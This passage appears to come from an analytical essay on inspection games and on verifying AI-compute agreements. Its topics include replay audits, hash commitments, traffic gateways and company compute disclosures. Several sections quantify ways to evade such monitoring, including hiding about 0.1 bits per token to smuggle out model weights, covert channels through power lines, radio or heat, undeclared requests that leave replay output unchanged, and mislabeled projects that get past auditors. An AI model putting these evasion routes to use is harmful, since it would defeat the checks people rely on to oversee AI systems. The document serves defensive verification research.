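In these games the host keeps cheating after the inspector has caught it, perhaps hundreds of times, which most treaties would not survive. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) instead models a firm that loses all future gains from violations as soon as an audit detects one. Until then, the public sees either no audit or an audit that found nothing, and that audit may have missed a violation.

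An inspector in this position has only clean checks to learn from, and they are hard to interpret. Suppose a route is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and the host violates there in 5% of periods either way. A check comes back clean with probability 0.99 if the route is flawed and 0.96 if it is sound, so ten clean checks raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 58%. If the host instead violates in 5% of periods when the route is flawed and never when it is sound, the same ten clean checks lower the probability of a flaw to 47%. Unless the inspector knows how the host behaves, it can't tell whether a clean record should make it more or less suspicious of its equipment.

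Repeated cheating is still dangerous for the host because the risk of being caught accumulates. If the inspector picks a route at random each time and the host always uses the flawed one, the host escapes ten checks in a row only 35% of the time. On average it gets away with nine violations before the inspector catches it. If the inspector knew about the flaw too, the average would be 5.25. Secrecy gives a host that wants as many violations as possible almost four extra on average, while a host that needs only one keeps the whole one-shot advantage.

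Aumann and Maschler's theorem doesn't apply directly here, because it concerns long-run average payoffs. They defended this choice partly by arguing that players often don't know how long a game will last. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend part of the theorem to other payoffs that don't change when a finite number of periods are changed. They prove that the most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u(p), and that it can guarantee this by revealing at the start whatever it is going to reveal.

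A rule under which one detection ends the game violates their condition. Without the condition, and sometimes even with it, a game may have no single value, because the best result one side can guarantee differs from the best the other can guarantee. An inspector would then have to report a range. A treaty with a fixed number of inspection periods avoids this problem, since every finite zero-sum game has a value.

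### Violations the inspector has already missed

In von Stengel's recursive inspection games, where the inspector has fewer visits than periods, the first detection also ends the game. After any other period the players move on to a shorter game of the same kind, but an inspector who made no visit doesn't know which one. The host may have complied and still have all its planned violations left, or it may have completed one and collected the reward. In the earlier example, this ignorance did no harm because the inspector's best schedule was the same in both cases. Von Stengel proves that the best schedule is the same only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

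With two periods and one visit left, a reward of r for the next violation and a penalty of f, the inspector should visit in the first of the two periods with probability

r / (2r + f).

Suppose a host diverts nuclear material in two steps. The first is worth 1 unit, and the second is worth 3 because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. If the penalty is 1 for the first step and 3 for the second, the inspector should visit with probability 1/3 whether or not the first step has already happened. If the penalty is 1 for both, the right probability is 1/3 before the first step and 3/7 after it, but the inspector doesn't know whether the first step has happened.

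The proportional penalty is a strong assumption, since a state may well face similar sanctions for the first diversion and the last. Von Stengel leaves open how to solve these games in general without that assumption. The model also assumes that a visit during a violation always reveals it, which may not hold if the verification system has a hidden flaw. If visits can miss violations, the inspector is also unsure whether violations occurred in the periods when it did visit.

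### Choices the host makes in the open

An inspector can see some of what a host does even without ever detecting a violation. The host may dispute where a sensor should go, ask to postpone a visit, or refuse access to a building, as North Korea did with its two waste sites. If it does these things more often where it has something to hide, it gives away information in the way Aumann and Maschler described.

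Suppose the host objects to closer monitoring 60% of the time on the flawed route and 20% of the time on the sound one, where it objects for ordinary reasons such as military secrecy. The inspector proposes closer monitoring of route 1. If the host objects, the probability that route 1 is flawed rises from 50% to 75%. If it agrees, the probability falls to 33%.

In either case, with one violation to catch and no extra monitoring in place, the inspector's best response is to check the more suspicious route 80% of the time. If q is the probability that this route is the flawed one, the detection probability is 0.04 + 0.12q. This is 0.13 after an objection and 0.12 after an agreement, for an average of 0.124. If the host objected equally often on both routes, the detection probability would be only 0.10. The host should therefore object selectively only if keeping the monitoring away is worth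 more to it than the information it gives up.

The host could also try to mislead the inspector by objecting mainly on the sound route. This works only if the inspector doesn't expect it, because an inspector who knew the host's habits would learn as much from a decoy as from a sincere objection. In practice, an inspector has few past disputes to learn those habits from, so the 60% and 20% in this example would be guesses.

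An objection is also weak evidence that the host is cheating at all, because compliant hosts object too. If 20% of hosts cheat and behave as above, and compliant hosts object 20% of the time on any route, one objection raises the probability of cheating from 20% to 33%.

The inspector also gives away information, both by favoring one route and by not inspecting. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, the firm can learn something about the inspector's capacity from periods without an audit.

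## Measures that narrow the gap, and what they cost

A host may know when inspectors will come, where a device is weak or what lies behind a closed door. Most countermeasures remove only one of these advantages, and many require the host to give up some secrecy, which it may refuse to do.

### Random challenges

Before 1991 Iraq could plan around the inspectors' fixed visits each April and November. An inspector can keep the host from knowing what will be checked by choosing at random, after the host can no longer change the evidence undetected. In a data center, the host would first send the inspector a cryptographic hash of each record of its work. A hash is a short string computed from the record that doesn't reveal its contents but would be different if the record were changed. The inspector then picks some hashes at random, and the host must supply the records behind them for replay,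 in which other computers repeat the calculations and compare the results.

If the inspector replays a fraction r of all computations and the host has falsified N of them, the chance that the inspector draws none of the false ones is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

If the inspector replays a random 0.1% of computations, the probability that 1,000 false ones all escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Knowing which records are false doesn't help the host, because it can't predict which ones the inspector will draw. The host can still keep its risk low by falsifying few computations, since 100 false ones would all escape about 90% of the time. An agreement that relies on sampling therefore also needs to limit how much a single computation can achieve.

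The number of replays needed depends on whether the inspector is trying to detect a given percentage of false records or a given number. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that 3,200 random replays have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. But if there are a billion records, 0.1% is a million. If the host needs only 1,000 false records among that billion, 3,200 replays would catch it about 0.3% of the time. Raising that chance to 63% would take a million replays, or 0.1% of the records.

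These figures assume that replaying a false record always exposes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the replay has a hidden flaw and accepts every false record of the kind the host would use. An inspector who averages over this uncertainty might model the replay as catching nine false records in ten.

| False computations | Chance of escape if the replay is sound | Inspector's estimate from the average | Correct average with a 10% chance of a flaw |
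|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 10.0% |

All the replays share the flaw, so running more of them cannot reduce the average chance of escape below 10%. A host that knows about the flaw can falsify any number of records without being caught. The corrupted reference recordings that Kimpson studied cause the same problem, because every later comparison relies on the same bad reference. Random selection keeps the host from knowing what the inspector will check, but the host can still know how well the check works.

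### Equipment that neither side has to trust

An inspector who relies on the host's processor may worry about tampering, while using the inspector's processor instead may leave the host worried about spying. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a data center's traffic with a gateway that needs no processor trusted by both sides. They cite a survey of chip manufacturing for the conclusion that no single technique can rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary.

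All traffic between the AI chips and the outside world would pass through the gateway, which would overwrite packet header fields that could carry a secret message. It would also release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried less information. Some header fields need unpredictable values for security. To fill them, each side's device would commit to a random number before either revealed its own, and the gateway would combine the two. Another processor would hash the packets' contents and send only the hashes to the inspector.

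Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without doing any computing, give each side a copy of the signal at important points. The host can then confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the host's equipment didn't alter them. Because each side can check the other's processors against its own, a host could gain much less from controlling a chip's supply chain.

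The gateway doesn't remove the host's advantage of knowing the building. The design assumes that data can leave the data center only through the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues point out that radio signals, power lines and heat could also carry messages from a site the host controls. They compare the problem to an insider threat, since the inspector is trying to stop the host from communicating secretly with its own machines. The gateway also can't reveal a hidden data center. At a known one, it is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, but not to prevent the work itself. The complete device still needs testing on real hardware.

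The largest remaining gap is in the AI's own answers. If replay tolerates small differences, a host can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Across 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the host controls every answer. Faked hardware failures would carry only about a kilobit a day.

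Replay has had to tolerate small differences because chips round their results after each step, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Cankaya found that standard software on Nvidia chips nearly always adds numbers in a reproducible order, and that replays differ mainly because the inspector lacks information. If the host records the chip model, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together, a replay can match the original bit for bit. The exceptions were some models compressed to integer formats, where the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

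Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts a chip's results, so an inspector wouldn't need the same chips as the host. In one test it matched all 71 million intermediate values. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of typical length a day would take at least 30 server processors, and that checking 32,000 very long ones a day would take at least 2,750.

Exact replay could close most of the gap in the answers, but so far Cankaya has shown it only for running models, not for training them, and only on Nvidia chips. The prediction program covers a small model with a simpler design than most leading models. Replay would usually reveal an undeclared request processed alongside the declared ones, because the extra request changes the rounding, but for some batch sizes and many long prompts the output stays the same. A host can find those cases by testing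 its own chips, and an inspector would have to run the same tests to find them. Even an exact match shows only that the declared program produced the recorded output, not whether the agreement allows that program.

### Wider access after Iraq

The IAEA's main response to what inspectors had missed at Tuwaitha was the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors may go anywhere on a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They may also take environmental samples, such as the wipes that had exposed North Korea's false declaration.

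Suppose a site like Tuwaitha has 200 buildings, ten of them contain secret work, and inspectors who enter one of those ten always recognize the work. If all ten were outside the declared areas, inspectors under the old rules would have had no chance of finding any of it. If they can pick any five buildings at random, their chance of finding some of it is about 23%, and intelligence about where to look would raise that chance.

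Under the protocol, a state can no longer know that certain buildings will stay closed to inspectors, which was the knowledge that helped Iraq most. The protocol helps less with secret sites elsewhere, since inspectors need some reason to ask about a particular place. States can decline to adopt it, and those that adopt it can arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons.

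Short-notice inspections would be less useful in a data center than in a nuclear facility, because an operator can stop a computing job in seconds, while removing every trace of enriched uranium from a building is difficult. Surprise visits would work better if the host had already committed to its records, since inspectors could then compare those records with the machines they found running.

### Testing with the host's access

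A red team, whose members act as cheaters, can look for hidden flaws before a host exploits them. Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to test their gateway and the wider monitoring scheme this way. To learn what a host could learn, the team would need time, building plans, spare devices to take apart, permission to run its own workloads and access to the sensor readings.

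Suppose a host has a device for five years and keeps one team searching it continuously for flaws. The inspector's testers work equally fast. The time each side needs to find a given flaw is random, with the average shown in the table. The other columns give the probability that the host finds the flaw and the testers don't.

| Average search needed to find the flaw | Only the host finds it, after 3 team-months of testing | Only the host finds it, after 30 team-months of testing |
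|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 0% |
| 2 years | 81% | 26% |
| 20 years | 22% | 20% |

A short test removes the easy flaws but leaves most of those that take a couple of years to find. Ten teams working for three months would find many more of these. Extra testing makes little difference to the hardest flaws, but the host will probably miss those too.

Two teams that work separately can also help estimate how many flaws remain. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the second team has rediscovered half of the first team's flaws. This suggests it found about half of all flaws, so there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about five. The estimate is too low if some flaws are harder to find than others, because both teams tend to find the same easy ones.

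Over years of custody, the host learns things that laboratory tests cannot show, such as how a device ages in a particular building, how often it fails and how inspectors respond to a fault. A supplier may also alter devices after the tests. Inspectors can reduce this advantage by swapping devices at random and taking apart the ones they remove, though the host must then accept more visits and more foreign equipment.

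Red teams can also stage violations, but the detection rate they measure depends on who chooses the routes. In the earlier example of 1,000 routes, test violations spread over all of them were detected 60% of the time. If a red team first studied the system and then picked its own routes, the rate would fall toward 30%. An inspector facing an informed host needs to know this lower rate.

### Publishing or hiding what testers find

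Once testers find a flaw, someone has to decide whom to tell. Research on terrorism offers limited guidance. Nikoofal and Zhuang start from the common view that a government gains by revealing its defenses, because it can then influence which target a terrorist chooses. They find that this advantage can shrink if the government misjudges how much the attacker values each target. But revealing how strong defenses are differs from revealing where they fail, and the earlier two-route inspection game is a closer guide to revealing flaws.

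In that game, the detection probability was 0.40 if only the inspector knew which route was flawed, 0.25 if neither side knew, 0.16 if both knew and 0.10 if only the host knew. Suppose an independent laboratory discovers the flaw and thinks there is a probability k that the host already knows. If the laboratory stays silent, the detection probability is

0.25(1 − k) + 0.10k = 0.25 − 0.15k.

Publishing makes the probability 0.16, which is better than silence only if k is above 0.6. Telling only the inspector is never worse than publishing, because the inspector can guarantee 0.16 whatever the host knows. If k is 0.2, silence gives 0.22, while an inspector who learned of the flaw privately could reach 0.32 by always checking the sound route.

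Publication becomes more attractive if it leads to a repair. With both routes at 0.8, the inspector would detect 0.40 of violations. If the repair takes the first three months of a one-year agreement and a violation is equally likely at any time, the average detection rate is 0.34, which is better than silence whatever the host knew. But a host that can choose its date will act before the repair is finished and face a detection rate of only 0.16, so the inspector should concentrate extra checks in those months. Keeping the flaw secret during a repair is difficult because the equipment is in the host's building and the host can see which part the inspector replaces.

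### What access costs the host

Inspectors could learn much more if they could go everywhere, open every machine and read every record. The main objection is that few states would sign an agreement allowing this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the military advantage it gains than keep its promises, and that sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

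In their model, a state that arms in secret succeeds in any given period with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Success also becomes public, so the state loses the rewards of the agreement either way. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the agreement can deter it if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k,

where S is the largest reward the agreement can offer, G is what the new weapons are worth compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. With λ = 0.2, S = 50, G = 150 and k = 5, the right side is 25, so τ must be at least 0.375.

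Suppose that any access which raised τ above 0.45 would reveal too many military secrets. An agreement is still possible with τ between 0.375 and 0.45. But if the host knows of a flaw that cuts the true detection probability by a fifth, even the most intrusive acceptable access gives a probability of only 0.36, which is below the 0.375 needed to deter. The host's knowledge advantage therefore increases the access needed without making the host more willing to grant it.

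Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. By their account, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, so its obstruction was poor evidence that it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without permission.

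The trade-off is worse, in their view, where a site holds other secrets or where a forbidden activity closely resembles a civilian one. A data center has both problems, since it may contain valuable models, training methods and customers' data, and the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Inspectors therefore have to accept part of the host's knowledge advantage to have an agreement at all, and if they insisted on removing all of it, they might get no access.

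### Checking records without reading them

Researchers on AI verification hope to reduce how much the host must disclose by letting inspectors test claims without seeing the underlying data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the host keeps its own records and the inspector holds only commitments to them. When the inspector challenges a random subset, those records go into a secure evaluation environment, which reports the result in a format agreed in advance. Both sides need to trust only analog components that they can inspect. A version titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes two rival states with the world's best hacking capabilities, and aims to make evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

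Limiting how fast data can leak from an evaluation environment protects large secrets better than small ones. If the environment could leak at most 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a four-page description of a new training method might take under two minutes. A host would therefore have good reason to trust the system with its models but still keep descriptions of its best ideas out of it.

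A fixed reporting format also limits what inspectors can discover. At Tarmiya, they noticed an electrical load that didn't fit the official account, and in North Korea they dated plutonium by a method the government apparently hadn't anticipated. A system limited to agreed questions would have missed both. Limiting the questions to protect confidentiality can make a host willing to allow a check, but the host then knows exactly which questions it has to be able to answer.

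Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting the host prove mathematically that a statement about its records is true without revealing anything else. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the prevailing view that such proofs are impractical for training at the largest scale. The proofs can also have hidden flaws. If a programmer leaves out a necessary condition, the host may be able to produce a proof of a false statement that the inspector's software will accept.

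### Plan A and company audits

These trade-offs came up in the debate over *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario for slowing AI development that the AI Futures Project, a research group, released on 9 July 2026. The next day, in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) listed research that could show whether the plan was feasible. The verification section includes ways to let data centers run AI models but not train new ones.

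One proposal is to remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and restrict the slower one. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send a full update for a model with a trillion parameters. But some training methods send far less data. A rough extrapolation from a much smaller model suggests that, with these methods, the restriction might slow training only tenfold, well short of the thousandfold slowdown one reader of the plan wanted. Nobody has shown how well these methods work across thousands of racks.

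Plan A also suggests wiping each rack's memory regularly, so that undeclared training can't build up. An early test took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Supporters replied that keeping storage drives out of the racks would avoid the leftover data and might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

People disagreed about whose computers should run the replay. A machine the inspector trusts can show exactly which program ran, but it might leak the host's secrets. The secrets are safer on a machine that only the host trusts, but then the inspector can't see the program. With a list of approved programs and models, the inspector would only need to check whether the host ran something on the list. Supporters said the plan already included such a list.

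Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this conflict over trust, but in one small experiment they took more than a million times as much computing as the original work. A data center that used 0.1% of its capacity for proofs could prove one token in a billion. The experimenter first estimated that, at that rate, a host could smuggle out a few gigabytes before it should expect to be caught. The experimenter later raised the estimate to tens of terabytes, because each false step could carry about 30 kilobytes rather than a single token. Public discussion exposed this roughly 10,000-fold error within weeks, but a host working in private could have found it and not disclosed it.

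None of this is ready for use, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centers could reopen. The host would suffer less economic harm than in a shutdown, but would have to let inspectors check what its machines were doing.

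*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, which applies to companies instead of states. AI companies would regularly report how they use their computing power, and outside auditors would check the reports. The auditors would have to verify that the computing they can see matches the reports and that there is no hidden computing elsewhere. These tasks correspond roughly to the declared and undeclared halves of Baker and colleagues' framework.

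*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which companies would log every computing job, separate research that makes AI more capable from other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also describe a random sample of projects that the company classed as not improving capabilities, for example 30, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. If 10% of the computing in this category were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. But the company knows what each project is really for, and a misleading description could still get past the auditor.

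Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. When they posted the proposal on their group's blog a day later, they added that they were not very confident in any given detail.

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. The proposal considers capping capabilities research at 15% of computing. If the error is 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%. For a company with 100,000 chips, the error could leave up to 6,000 chips unaccounted for in the first case and 900 in the second.

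The 6% figure is an estimate of how much computing a company could misreport, not of how likely it is to be caught. It also depends on which attacks the auditors anticipate, so a company that had found a method they hadn't thought of could misreport more. Dean and Larsen worry most about work on computers outside the company's reported total and about capabilities research labeled as something else, both of which can happen without deliberate deception.
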